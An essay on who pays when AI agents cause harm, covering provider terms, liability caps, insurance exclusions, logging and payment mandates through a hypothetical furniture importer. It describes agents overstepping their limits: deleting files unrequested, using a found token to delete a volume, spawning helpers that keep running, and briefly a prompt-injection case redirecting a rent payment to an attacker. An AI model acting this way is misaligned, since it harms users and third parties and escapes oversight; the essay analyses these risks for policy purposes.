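The software firm may never need to argue about the clerk's approval if its contract with the importer already determines who pays. AI companies usually write these contracts, and most customers accept them without negotiating.

### What users agree to

OpenAI added a clause about agents to its terms on 30 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' online terms. The November version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf", where "they" means Dots and OpenAI's other agentic features. Users must set limits, supervise the agent and review what it does. Users are also responsible for the agent's purchases and must promptly raise any errors with their bank or payment provider. The clause applies to consumers as well as businesses.

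OpenAI has no separate rule for an agent between tasks. On a broad reading of its clause, anything an agent does with a user's accounts is on that user's behalf, including tidying a folder between tasks without being asked. A user could reply that an action they never wanted was not on their behalf, and that the clause requires oversight "appropriate to the task", which makes little sense when there is no task. OpenAI would probably answer that the user gave the agent its access.

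Some of OpenAI's terms do address finished work. Customers must always verify information from ChatGPT for Healthcare, and users of its financial tools remain responsible for the decisions they make with those tools. After a handoff, OpenAI could use these terms much as the software firm would use the clerk's approval.

Under Anthropic's terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, users must make sure they have the authority before letting Claude act on another company's service. A user has to consider this when connecting an account, but the agent could misuse the access months later. The business terms of xAI, which makes the Grok models, hold a customer responsible for "any and all actions" that it or its permitted users take in its accounts. That wording suits employees with passwords better than an agent that starts work by itself. Neither clause has separate rules for the time between tasks,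 during tasks and after handoff.

Providers accept one kind of risk through indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's loss. OpenAI indemnifies API and enterprise customers against claims that its models' output infringes intellectual property. Exceptions include test versions and output that a customer combines with another company's products. Agents often work through other companies' products, so the second exception could matter a great deal.

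*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google offer similar indemnities. These are useful to a customer whose chatbot copies a novelist's work, but none of them covers bodily injury, defamation or harm from an agent's autonomous acts, such as deleting a supplier's files.

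### A $2,400 limit on a $90,000 loss

OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. CSIS describes other providers' terms as comparable. If the importer's software firm used the same clause and charged $200 a month, it would owe at most $2,400.

The order for 2,000 chairs cost the importer $90,000. If a court put 60 per cent of the fault on the software firm, the importer would recover $54,000 without the cap. With the cap, it would recover $2,400, less than 3 per cent of its loss. If it had been a subscriber for only three months, it would recover $600.

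The cap would also limit the firm's share of the customs penalty to $2,400 in all five versions of the clerk's approval, where it otherwise ranged from $2,500 to $20,000. The firm would therefore save almost nothing by giving better warnings. If the cap applies to the total of all claims under the agreement, a claim over the chair order could use it up and leave nothing for the penalty.

Some limit is reasonable, because a firm that earns $2,400 a year from a customer can't promise to cover every order that customer might place, and the importer knows better than the firm how large its orders can be. But the monthly fee has little to do with how much damage an agent can cause. A more sensible contract would set a higher limit for failures the firm can prevent, such as placing a large order without confirmation. The importer might struggle to negotiate one. According to CSIS, even large companies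 report accepting terms from AI providers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few AI providers.

### Outsiders and weaker parties

The supplier never agreed to the cap, so under the rule of privity the software firm can't enforce it against the supplier. In the version where the firm's own schedule started the deletion, the firm's 70 per cent share came to $28,000. The firm could therefore owe the supplier more than eleven times the most it could owe its own customer. It might then try to recover the $28,000 from the importer under a clause making users responsible for their agents' actions. If that worked, the importer would bear a loss that the court had assigned to the firm.

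Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it could only ask for help after the breach. CSIS reports that Hugging Face requested a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed.

IMDA's working group expected parties with less bargaining power to end up with most of the risk. A stronger party could disclaim responsibility and also reserve the right to cancel any contract its agent made. A large retailer could then hold a small manufacturer to the contracts that favored the retailer and cancel the others. Singapore law already limits some disclaimers. The group wanted further study of other protections, including simpler ways to resolve disputes and legal presumptions that would make fault easier to prove.

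### What ordinary business policies were written for

General liability insurance covers claims that a business injured someone, damaged property or committed certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Professional liability insurance, which American insurers often call errors and omissions (E&O), covers mistakes in a firm's services. Technology firms buy a version that also covers their products. Cyber insurance covers hacking, data breaches and some kinds of fraud. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) adds that a cyber or property policy may cover a business interruption, for example when a logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain.

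Most of these policies neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent" coverage. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies. AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it would benefit if businesses worried about their existing policies. Silence usually helps a policyholder who makes a claim today, but the insurer never charged for the risk and may look for reasons not to pay.

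Cyber insurance is a poor fit for many agent failures because it is largely designed for losses caused by intruders. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) points out that an agent can cause large losses without any security breach. The importer's agent, for example, deleted the supplier's files using access the importer had given it. CSIS describes advice, drawn up with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, to check how cyber and technology E&O policies define "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what an agent does on its own.

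Coverage also depends on how the victim words the claim, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*. If the supplier alleges that defective software deleted its files, the claim belongs under a technology E&O policy. If it alleges that someone failed to secure a shared folder, the claim looks more like a cyber insurance claim. The supplier has probably never seen either policy, so it could easily word its claim in a way that no policy covers.

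The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate policy and found that some of the risks have no policy at all. That is more worrying than the number of exclusions in its widely quoted table, which marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A business needs only one suitable policy for each risk, and most of those combinations would be excluded without AI too. For example, nobody expects employment insurance to pay for a patent dispute.

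### The generative AI exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for American insurers. From January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* sets out:

| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
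| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate policy for products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Completed operations" coverage pays when finished work later causes harm, for example when a shelf falls a month after the carpenter put it up. It is the closest thing in ordinary insurance to a separate rule for the time after handoff. The AI exclusion CG 35 08 changes only policies sold separately for products and completed work (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025), although Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes it as the form aimed at completed operations coverage. An ordinary general liability policy usually includes that coverage too, and a different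 form, CG 40 47, excludes AI from it. A business that checks its general liability policy only for CG 35 08 could miss the exclusion that affects its finished work.

CG 35 08 defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", and Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes the same definition from CG 40 47. An agent built on a language model meets this definition whether it was idle, working or finished, and whether or not anyone approved its work.

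Human approval may therefore matter less for coverage than for liability. Suppose an agent calculates the load on a beam, an engineer checks the figure carelessly, and the beam falls on someone. A court might put most of the blame on the engineer, but the insurer could still argue that the injury arose from generative AI. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurance broker's guide, warns that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. The engineer's firm could then be liable for the injury and have no insurance to cover it.

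Rosanes reports that a review of state filings found 4,078 generative AI exclusion records by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force. They covered every state except Minnesota. A record shows that an insurer may use an exclusion in a state, but not how many policies contain it.

Some insurers have sought broader AI exclusions. W. R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose coverage because of a claimant's mistaken allegation. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* calls this the first "absolute" AI exclusion and reports that Berkley introduced it in several specialty types of liability insurance. AIG also filed for an exclusion but told regulators it had no current plans to use it.

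State regulators approved more than 80 per cent of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI from general liability policies, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. The 80 per cent figure does not cover Berkley's broader wording.

Anat Lior, the law professor who compared rogue agents to self-driving cars, doubts that insurers will keep excluding AI broadly. She told Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, that existing policies cover much of its use. Malpractice insurance, for example, covers doctors who use AI. As more firms use AI for everyday work, policies that exclude it will cover less of what they do, and firms may stop buying them. But insurers may first narrow their exclusions to agents. In July, ISO confirmed that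 it was drafting exclusions specifically for agentic AI.

### Policies made for AI

A few insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI. The main ones CSIS describes pay for different things, which affects whether they would cover an agent between tasks. The last column is an inference from what triggers each policy.

| Policy | When it pays | Would it cover an idle agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | The AI performs worse than an agreed target | Probably not, unless the target covers unrequested actions |
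| Armilla | The AI underperforms, gives false or inaccurate results, or breaks regulations | Perhaps, if deleting files counts as underperforming |
| Testudo | Someone brings a legal claim over the customer's use of generative AI | Probably, if a victim sues and leaving the agent on counts as use |
| AXA XL's cyber add-on | Data poisoning, certain infringement claims, or breaches of the EU's AI Act | Probably not, for most accidents |

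Munich Re's approach works well for an agent that checks invoices, because the insurer can count its errors. It is hard to measure the accuracy of an agent that should have been doing nothing. Testudo's policy avoids that problem by covering lawsuits, but it would not reimburse the importer for its own chairs. The policy is also "claims-made", meaning the victim has to make the claim while the policy is in force. A business that stops using an agent and cancels its insurance could have no coverage when someone discovers an old mistake.

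AXA XL's add-on covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT, as the importer and most other small businesses do. Insurers can more easily inspect a model that the customer controls, but customers who depend on someone else's model probably need the insurance more.

AIUC offers up to $50 million of coverage per customer, and Armilla up to $25 million. Fortune (2025) reported at AIUC's launch that the company's insurance was part of a system of audits and certification built around a safety standard called AIUC-1. How well that system covers an agent between tasks would depend largely on whether the auditors watched what it did when it had no assigned work. In June 2026 another insurer, CFC, added explicit AI coverage to seven of its products. Contractors have fewer choices. Rosanes reports that the review of state filings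 found no standalone policy sold through state-regulated insurers that replaced the coverage the exclusions had removed.

Limits of $25 million or $50 million would easily cover the importer's three losses, but they are small compared with the amounts at stake in lawsuits against the largest AI companies. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

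### Will insurers make agents safer?

An insurer saves money when its customers have fewer accidents. Suppose one customer in 200 loses $40,000 each year because an agent permanently deletes files. The insurer has to collect an average of $200 per customer to pay those claims. If moving deleted files to a bin for 30 days prevents 90% of the losses, the cost falls to $20 per customer. The insurer can require the bin or offer a discount to firms that use one. A software firm that ignored the supplier's interests may still respond to a lower premium.

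*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives historical examples of insurers promoting safety. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build with brick, and car insurers later funded crash-test ratings. After American states made employers clearly liable for workplace accidents, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also improved in that period, so insurers weren't solely responsible for the decline.

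Trout, who works at AIUC, argues that insurers can price AI without decades of accident records by testing systems to try to make them fail. This is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power station. An insurer could, for instance, leave an agent running overnight in a copy of the importer's shared folder and check the files in the morning. The test would be most useful for the period between tasks, when the customer is least likely to be watching. The insurer might need to repeat it after every model update.

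The most relevant recent example, cyber insurance, gives reasons for doubt. CSIS summarises research by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage instead of demanding better security. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped fund further attacks. Trout replies that insurers have since improved and now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication.

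But Trout agrees that liability insurers can reduce their costs without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An insurer covering agents could do the same after a deletion like the importer's, making the software firm less likely to learn what went wrong. Trout therefore wants governments to require more transparency and assign liability more clearly. That seems right, because an insurer has little reason to prevent harm that its customer won't have to pay for.

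Insurers that exclude AI from coverage set no safety standards for it. A business might respond by using fewer agents, or it might use them without insurance. Using them uninsured leaves victims with less money and makes no one more careful, at least if the business has little to lose.

### An insurance stack and mutual pools

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC report behind the estimate of silent coverage, sets out an eight-part "insurance stack" to make agents easier to insure: incident data, catastrophe models, standards, contract design, customer selection, pricing, monitoring and claims handling. The report, whose co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, predicts that the industry could offer coverage limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if it coordinates. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the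 industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. Sellers of AI insurance do stand to gain from the warnings, but shared incident data would help even an insurer who thinks the risk is small, because good data could confirm that view.

For agents, contract design could be the most valuable part. With better accident data, insurers would know how often agents delete files at night, but not which of two policies should pay when one does.

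In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) proposes pools in which businesses from the same industry insure one another, modeled on the Protection and Indemnity Clubs that shipowners began forming in 1855. Members share the cost of each other's accidents, so they have a reason to insist on good safety practices. Trout proposes a similar mutual insurer for AI developers, mainly to cover catastrophes, and notes that American nuclear power companies already have a mutual insurer.

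Pools work best when members have accidents at different times. Shipowners rarely lose all their ships in the same week, but one faulty update could hurt every furniture importer that uses the same model. If 10,000 of them lost $40,000 each, the total would be $400 million, more than OpenAI's reported coverage. A pool could reduce this danger by mixing industries and models, but its members would then know less about one another's risks. For very large losses, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also considers government support and catastrophe bonds, which pass some of the risk to investors.

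A mutual also protects only the people its members harm, so it would not help Shambaugh if the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun never joined. Covering operators who would rather not pay would require compulsory insurance.

### The importer's three losses

In this example, the software firm has technology E&O insurance, the importer has general liability and cyber insurance, and neither has a special AI policy. The firm's contract includes the $2,400 cap.

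| Loss | Policy most likely to pay | Could two insurers each point to the other? |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00: supplier's files, $40,000 | The firm's technology E&O policy | Yes, the firm's E&O insurer and the importer's cyber insurer |
| 10:00: unwanted chairs, $90,000 | The firm's technology E&O policy, up to the $2,400 cap | Unlikely, since the importer's policies do not cover a bad purchase |
| 16:00: customs penalty, $25,000 | The firm's technology E&O policy, up to whatever remains of the cap | Not with these policies, but possibly if the importer had bought AI insurance |

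The deletion most resembles the ride-hail gap. The firm's insurer could say that the importer had failed to control access to the folder. The importer's cyber insurer could answer that nobody broke in and that the software malfunctioned. General liability insurance probably wouldn't help, even without an AI exclusion, because insurers have spent years removing coverage for electronic data from those policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts such disputes, in which businesses blame the developer and developers blame the customer's settings.

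Each insurer covers a different company, whereas both ride-hail policies could cover the same driver. If both insurers refused to cover the loss, the two companies would still owe the supplier, but either might be unable to pay. Zhu recommends that policies include rules for dividing claims with several causes. Such a rule would work here only if both insurers had agreed to it, and they may never have dealt with each other.

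The dispute over the chairs is mainly about the contract. The firm might have a $1 million insurance policy, but the policy covers only what the firm owes, and the contract caps what it owes the importer at $2,400. The policy's deductible, the part of each claim that the firm pays itself, could easily exceed that. Better insurance for the firm would therefore not help the importer unless the firm also raised its cap. The importer could ask for a cap equal to the insurance limit, although the firm would probably charge more for it.

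A policy like Armilla's, which covers some regulatory violations, might help with the customs penalty. Its insurer could argue that the clerk made the mistake by approving the form, or that the firm's E&O insurer should pay first. The importer would also have to check whether the policy covers penalties and the deadline for reporting the claim. A claims-made policy that expired during the three weeks between the approval and the penalty may pay nothing, even though the importer was insured on the day the agent filled in the form.

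## How can anyone prove which phase an agent was in?

An insurer that covers the importer's agent only during tasks has to find out whether anyone asked for the tidying at 02:00. A ride-hail insurer can get the driver's log-on and log-off times because state laws require the company to share them. The importer's insurer depends on logs that the software firm designed and keeps, and the firm may have good reasons not to hand them over.

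### Why an agent's phase is hard to establish

A ride-hail driver moves from Period 1 to Period 2 by tapping a screen, and the app records the time. But an agent can work on a dozen requests at once. At 02:00 the importer's agent might be matching Monday's invoices, waiting for a reply to an email it sent on Friday, and tidying a folder that nobody asked it to tidy. No single phase describes all of this activity, so the record has to connect each action to a request or show that there was no request.

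The end of a task can be as unclear as the start. An agent may hand parts of a job to helper programs that keep running after it reports the job done, as the endless background programs in *Agents of Chaos* did.

Agents may also resume work from a summary, because the software often replaces the earlier part of a conversation with one when it gets too long for the model. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested how this affects permissions. A user gave the agent their landlord's bank details and asked it to read a notice, which contained an attacker's bank details. After the software had summarised the conversation, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Payment rules generated from the summary usually allowed a payment to the attacker, while rules generated from the user's own words never allowed one. The summary had listed both accounts side by side. A log that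 keeps only the summary could therefore misstate what the user authorised.

Even the order of events can be disputed. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) points out that events from several systems are difficult to put in order. If the chair seller's clock runs five seconds slow, its records may show the order arriving before the importer's employee asked for it.

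### What a usable record contains

For the importer's agent, a usable record would need seven items:

| Item | Main holder | Who else might have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the task, in their own words | Software firm | Importer, if it keeps its messages |
| When the task began and ended | Software firm | Usually nobody |
| Permissions in force | Software firm | The companies hosting the folder and the ordering account |
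| Model version | Software firm | Laboratory |
| Each action | Software firm | The service in which the agent acted |
| Each human approval | Software firm | Importer |
| Each handoff, including what the agent passed on | Software firm | Whoever received the work |

The software firm holds all seven and is also the party the supplier would most likely sue. It could benefit from this without forging anything. For example, it might keep logs for only 14 days to save money, and they would be gone when the customs penalty arrived after three weeks. US federal courts can let jurors presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit would not normally meet that test.

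Even if the logs survive, the supplier still has to get and understand them. IMDA's working group warned that cost, time and trade secrecy may make it impractical to establish the full facts. Even Hugging Face, a victim with much more technical expertise than a furniture supplier, had to ask OpenAI for a log of what OpenAI's agents had done.

Records held by outsiders are valuable because outsiders usually have less at stake, but these records often don't identify the agent. Claude Code's routines act under the user's name, so another service's log may look the same whether the user or the agent made a change. At PocketOS, the agent used a token it had found in a file, so the cloud provider's log might show only that someone with a valid token deleted the volume.

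### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

The importer could ask the agent in the morning why it deleted the files. The PocketOS agent answered a similar question by listing the rules it had broken, and its answer reads like a confession.

Burgess describes a language model as handling each exchange without memory of earlier ones, so the surrounding software has to send it whatever history it needs. When the importer asks its question, the model can't recall the night as a human witness could. It reads the log and writes a plausible explanation, much as an outsider with the same log could. If the software firm changed models overnight, the explanation would come from a model that wasn't running at 02:00.

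The agent's explanation can also depend on how someone phrases the question and on the software firm's background instructions. An agent told to describe all its work as "completing your requests" may describe the tidying that way too.

Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, since nobody had yet accused it of anything. But that reasoning still may not reveal what produced the decision, so it is best used as a lead. If the agent wrote that it was finishing Monday's invoices, someone can check whether Monday's request existed and was still open. Ordinary code should record when a task starts and ends, because a label written by the model would be another explanation that needs checking.

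### Identifying the agent and its authority

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a payment between a bank's agent and a corporate customer's agent. The agents connect using digital keys and access tokens, which establish only that each may use the other's system. The legal limits on what they may agree to are on paper or in separate systems that neither agent can read. If the companies later dispute the payment, neither has a record tying it to a particular agent and the authority that agent acted under.

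Financial companies and Singapore's central bank are working on ways to identify agents. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that the three companies are developing common standards for recognising agents that shop for users, while keeping their own risk controls. Tan's *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (2026) reports that the central bank said in November it would develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help financial institutions determine an agent's identity, authority and mandate. The central bank had already published a white paper in July, written with eight financial and payments companies. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, the white paper calls for banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent makes a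 payment or trade.

An identifier would help the supplier show which agent deleted its files, but the supplier would also need a record of the agent's authority to show whether anybody had asked for the deletion.

*Provable Authority* (2026), which sets out a protocol from the company ChainIT, gives an example of a signed authorisation. A manager named Jane lets an agent pay approved vendors within limits of $5,000 and $25,000. The system allows a routine invoice for $3,800. When the agent proposes paying a new vendor $50,000, Jane has to approve it personally. Her approval covers only that payment, and the system checks the next proposal against the original limits. This is a sensible way to stop a one-off approval from becoming a standing permission.

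*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) expects regulated payments between agents to need a fuller "evidence envelope". It would hold the mandate, budget, other party's identity, version of the policy in force, quote, payment, delivery receipt, accounting record and, if the agent referred the matter to someone else, the outcome. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can already allocate liability and that the missing part is practical proof of delegated authority. GLEIF has an interest in promoting identifiers, but the importer's case partly supports its argument, because negligence law could divide the $40,000 loss if a court knew who had started the run.

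### How AP2 records an absent user's approval

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is a specification for purchases by agents. It uses signed "mandates" to record what the user approved. Suppose the importer's employee asks for 200 chairs at $50 each and then goes into a meeting. Based on AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts a set of limits, such as 200 chairs and $10,000.
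2. A separate approval screen, which must run on ordinary code instead of a language model, shows the employee the limits and confirms who they are. It then creates two signed "open" mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Both name the agent's digital key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The employee leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs the exact order.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that order. Digital fingerprints link them to the order and to the employee's limits, so a later change to any of these documents would be detectable.
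5. The company that holds the importer's payment details checks the payment against the limits and issues a payment token.
6. The seller checks the order against the limits, and its payment processor checks the payment.
7. The seller and the processor issue signed receipts.

If the agent tried to order 2,000 chairs, the checks should fail, and the seller could ask the employee to approve the larger order. If both sides have switched on support for signed mandates, UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires the seller to refuse a checkout without one.

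AP2's biggest advantage over an ordinary log is that several parties hold copies of the evidence. The seller can produce the mandate for the goods, and the payment companies can produce the mandate for the payment, so the importer doesn't have to rely on the software firm.

But the agent drafts the limits, and AP2 does not govern how the agent works out what the user wants. If the employee said 200, but the agent wrote 2,000 and the employee approved the screen without reading it, the signed record would show approval of the wrong number. The importer would then be arguing about a hasty approval, as with the customs form.

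AP2 also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records, how to retrieve them, or how one shopping agent delegates to another. It recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, but a mandate that lasts a month could still be valid after the request behind it has ended. AP2 covers only purchases, so it would have recorded nothing about the deletion at 02:00.

### When does an agent's payment count as authorised?

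Good proof of what the user wanted doesn't always show that a payment was unauthorised. Suppose a shopper asks an agent for running shoes under $100, and it buys a $300 pair. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that if she gave the agent access to her bank account, US law presumes that she authorised the payment despite the agent's mistake. A credit card payment is authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers the same mistake. She can still dispute a credit card purchase if she didn't accept the shoes or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed.

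The presumption about bank accounts depends on her having handed over access, so it would probably still apply if the agent bought the shoes at 02:00 with no request pending. Here the phase makes little difference to whether the payment was authorised. The importer, as a business, could not rely on these consumer rules.

In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, according to Ashurst. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the payee, amount and timing, and whether there is an auditable record of this. A signed $100 limit could therefore be much more useful to a European shopper than to an American one who paid from a bank account. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that a British government consultation in July asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and unauthorised transactions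 should change for agents.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The system's provider and the business that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months would cover the three weeks before the customs penalty.

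These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Most ordinary agents will probably fall outside the duties even then. The list includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not bookkeeping, ordering chairs or filling in customs forms. Grabowski and Costea argue in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence payment agents* (2026) that the Act should expressly treat payments by agents as high-risk. That change would cover the chair order but not the deleted files.

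The required logs also might not show which phase an agent was in. The Act expressly requires the start and end time of each use only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, it requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the system works, which might not include who requested a task.

### The importer's log with a field missing

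A complete log of the importer's three losses might look like this, with the same model version throughout:

| Time | Who set the task | Permission in force | Action | Approval or handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 17:30–17:52 | Clerk: "match today's invoices" | Edit shared folder | Matched 40 invoices | Results sent to clerk |
| Tuesday 02:00–02:04 | Nobody; the firm's default schedule | Delete files in shared folder, granted by importer | Deleted supplier's designs | None |
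| Tuesday 10:00–10:02 | Employee: "order 200 chairs" | Place orders, no spending limit | Ordered 2,000 chairs | None |
| Tuesday 16:00–16:04 | Clerk: "draft the customs form" | Read invoices | Drafted form | Form handed over at 16:04 with no warning; clerk approved it at 16:06 |

The next table removes one field at a time. The amounts are guesses for a case where no other copy exists and the court believes whichever company benefits from the missing field. They do not reflect the contract's $2,400 cap.

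| Missing field | Loss | Firm pays with full log | Firm pays without the field | Argument that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the task | Files | $28,000 | $12,000 | The importer asked for the tidying |
| Who set the task | Chairs | $54,000 | $0 | The employee typed 2,000 |
| Start and end times | Files | $28,000 | $24,000 | The agent was still matching Monday's invoices |
| Permissions | Files | $28,000 | $36,000 | The importer never allowed deletion |
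| Model version | Files | $28,000 | $28,000 | None, unless one version had a known fault |
| Action | Files | $28,000 | $0 | A person with access deleted the files |
| Approval | Customs penalty | $17,500 | $25,000 | Nobody at the importer approved the form |
| Handoff | Customs penalty | $17,500 | $2,500 | The agent gave the clerk a specific warning |

The software firm pays more only when the record of the permissions or the approval is missing. If it cared only about lawsuits, it would keep those two records carefully and neglect most of the others. The importer can protect itself fairly easily by keeping its own copy of every request and form it receives. The supplier never sees the agent's instructions, so it has nothing to copy except perhaps the folder's history.

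## What rule would leave no phase without a payer?

The supplier could lose its claim because one line is missing from a log it has never seen. It would be safer under a rule that required payment first and left the companies to argue afterwards about which phase the agent was in. The ride-hail laws nearly did this for pedestrians. But applying them to AI agents relies on an analogy, and some differences between the two cases affect which rule would work.

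### How far does the ride-hail comparison go?

Several parts of California's 2014 law would suit AI agents. One is its rule that one insurer pays first without waiting for another to refuse. A similar law covering the 02:00 deletion would have specified in advance whether the software firm's insurer or the importer's had to pay the supplier and defend the claim. That insurer could then have recovered money from the other later.

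California also required the ride-hail company to cover claims from the first dollar if a driver's policy lapsed. Small software firms can let policies lapse too, or go bankrupt, so an agent law would need a laboratory, another insurer or an industry fund to pay claims in their place. The law would also keep the duty to share records, although an agent's log has to contain much more than log-on and log-off times.

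The comparison with ride-hailing fails on liability. A ride-hail driver who carelessly hit a pedestrian was always liable, and almost every state already required drivers to have some insurance, so legislatures mainly had to decide which insurer paid and how much. An AI agent cannot be liable, and nobody has to prove they are insured before running OpenClaw. If everyone connected with an agent took reasonable care, they may owe the supplier nothing, and liability insurance pays only what the insured owes. A law that copied the ride-hail insurance rules but left liability unchanged could require every software firm to hold $1 million of coverage and still leave the supplier with nothing.

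The losses differ too. Crashes mostly injure people and damage cars, and insurers have decades of figures on both. Nobody had good data on waiting drivers in 2014, but insurers could start from the figures for ordinary driving. Agents more often destroy data or waste money. Negligence law protects less well against those losses, and there is no comparable record of how often agents cause them. A legislature would struggle to set one coverage limit that suited both a furniture supplier's design files and a hospital's records.

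Uber also runs its own app, keeps the records and takes a share of each fare, so it was an obvious candidate to provide the insurance. But a laboratory, a software firm and a user may divide those roles for an agent. Free software such as OpenClaw may have no company in Uber's position.

Finally, crashes usually happen one at a time, whereas one faulty model update could cost 10,000 importers $40,000 each, as in the earlier example. If such a fault has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year, the insurer owes $2 million a year on average, but $400 million in a year when it happens. If each importer instead has its own independent 1-in-200 chance of losing $40,000, the average is the same, but the insurer will rarely see more than 70 claims a year, costing $2.8 million. An insurer that must pay first for agents therefore needs far larger reserves, or a limit on what it owes for any one fault.

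So the ride-hail laws are a good guide to the order in which insurers should pay, but not to who should be liable.

### A first payer for each phase

A legislature could copy the ride-hail periods fairly directly. Whoever set the agent's schedule would pay first for harm between tasks. During a task, the user would pay first for acts they had requested and the deployer for any others. After handoff, whoever accepted the work would pay first. Whoever paid could then recover from anyone else at fault.

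This rule puts the immediate cost on someone who could have reduced the risk. A software firm that pays for unrequested deletions has a reason to ship its agent with the nightly check switched off, and an importer that pays after approving a form has a reason to give its clerks more than two minutes to review it. Insurers could also price the phases separately. A shop that runs its agent only on request would not need coverage for agents that start on their own, which would keep small users' costs down.

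An agent can be in several phases at once, and insurers can dispute every boundary between them. The user's insurer will argue that nobody requested the act, and the deployer's insurer will argue that somebody did. The deployer's own logs will often settle the question.

Virginia's ride-hail law dealt with a failed app by presuming that the company's coverage was still in force. An agent law could similarly make the deployer pay first whenever its records don't show the phase. The software firm would then gain nothing at first by losing the record of who requested the tidying. This would be an improvement, but it wouldn't help when a complete record shows three overlapping tasks.

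### One payer around the clock

Legislators could avoid relying on the boundaries between phases by requiring the deployer to insure everything its agent does, much as some cities required of taxis. The supplier would only have to find out which business deployed the agent. That business's insurer could not refuse to pay on the grounds that the agent was idle or that a clerk had approved its work.

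Taxi insurance was hard on part-time drivers because they paid the same premium however little they drove. Agents leave detailed records of use, so an insurer could charge according to the number of customers and what each agent is allowed to do. The average of $200 per customer given earlier for permanent deletions is about 8 per cent of a $2,400 subscription, and keeping deleted files in a bin for 30 days would reduce that to less than 1 per cent.

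Small firms would have more trouble with an insurer's fixed costs. If the cheapest policy cost $10,000, a start-up with ten customers would spend 42 per cent of its $24,000 revenue on insurance, while a firm with 1,000 customers would spend about 0.4 per cent of its $2.4 million. Compulsory insurance could drive out small deployers even if their agents were perfectly safe.

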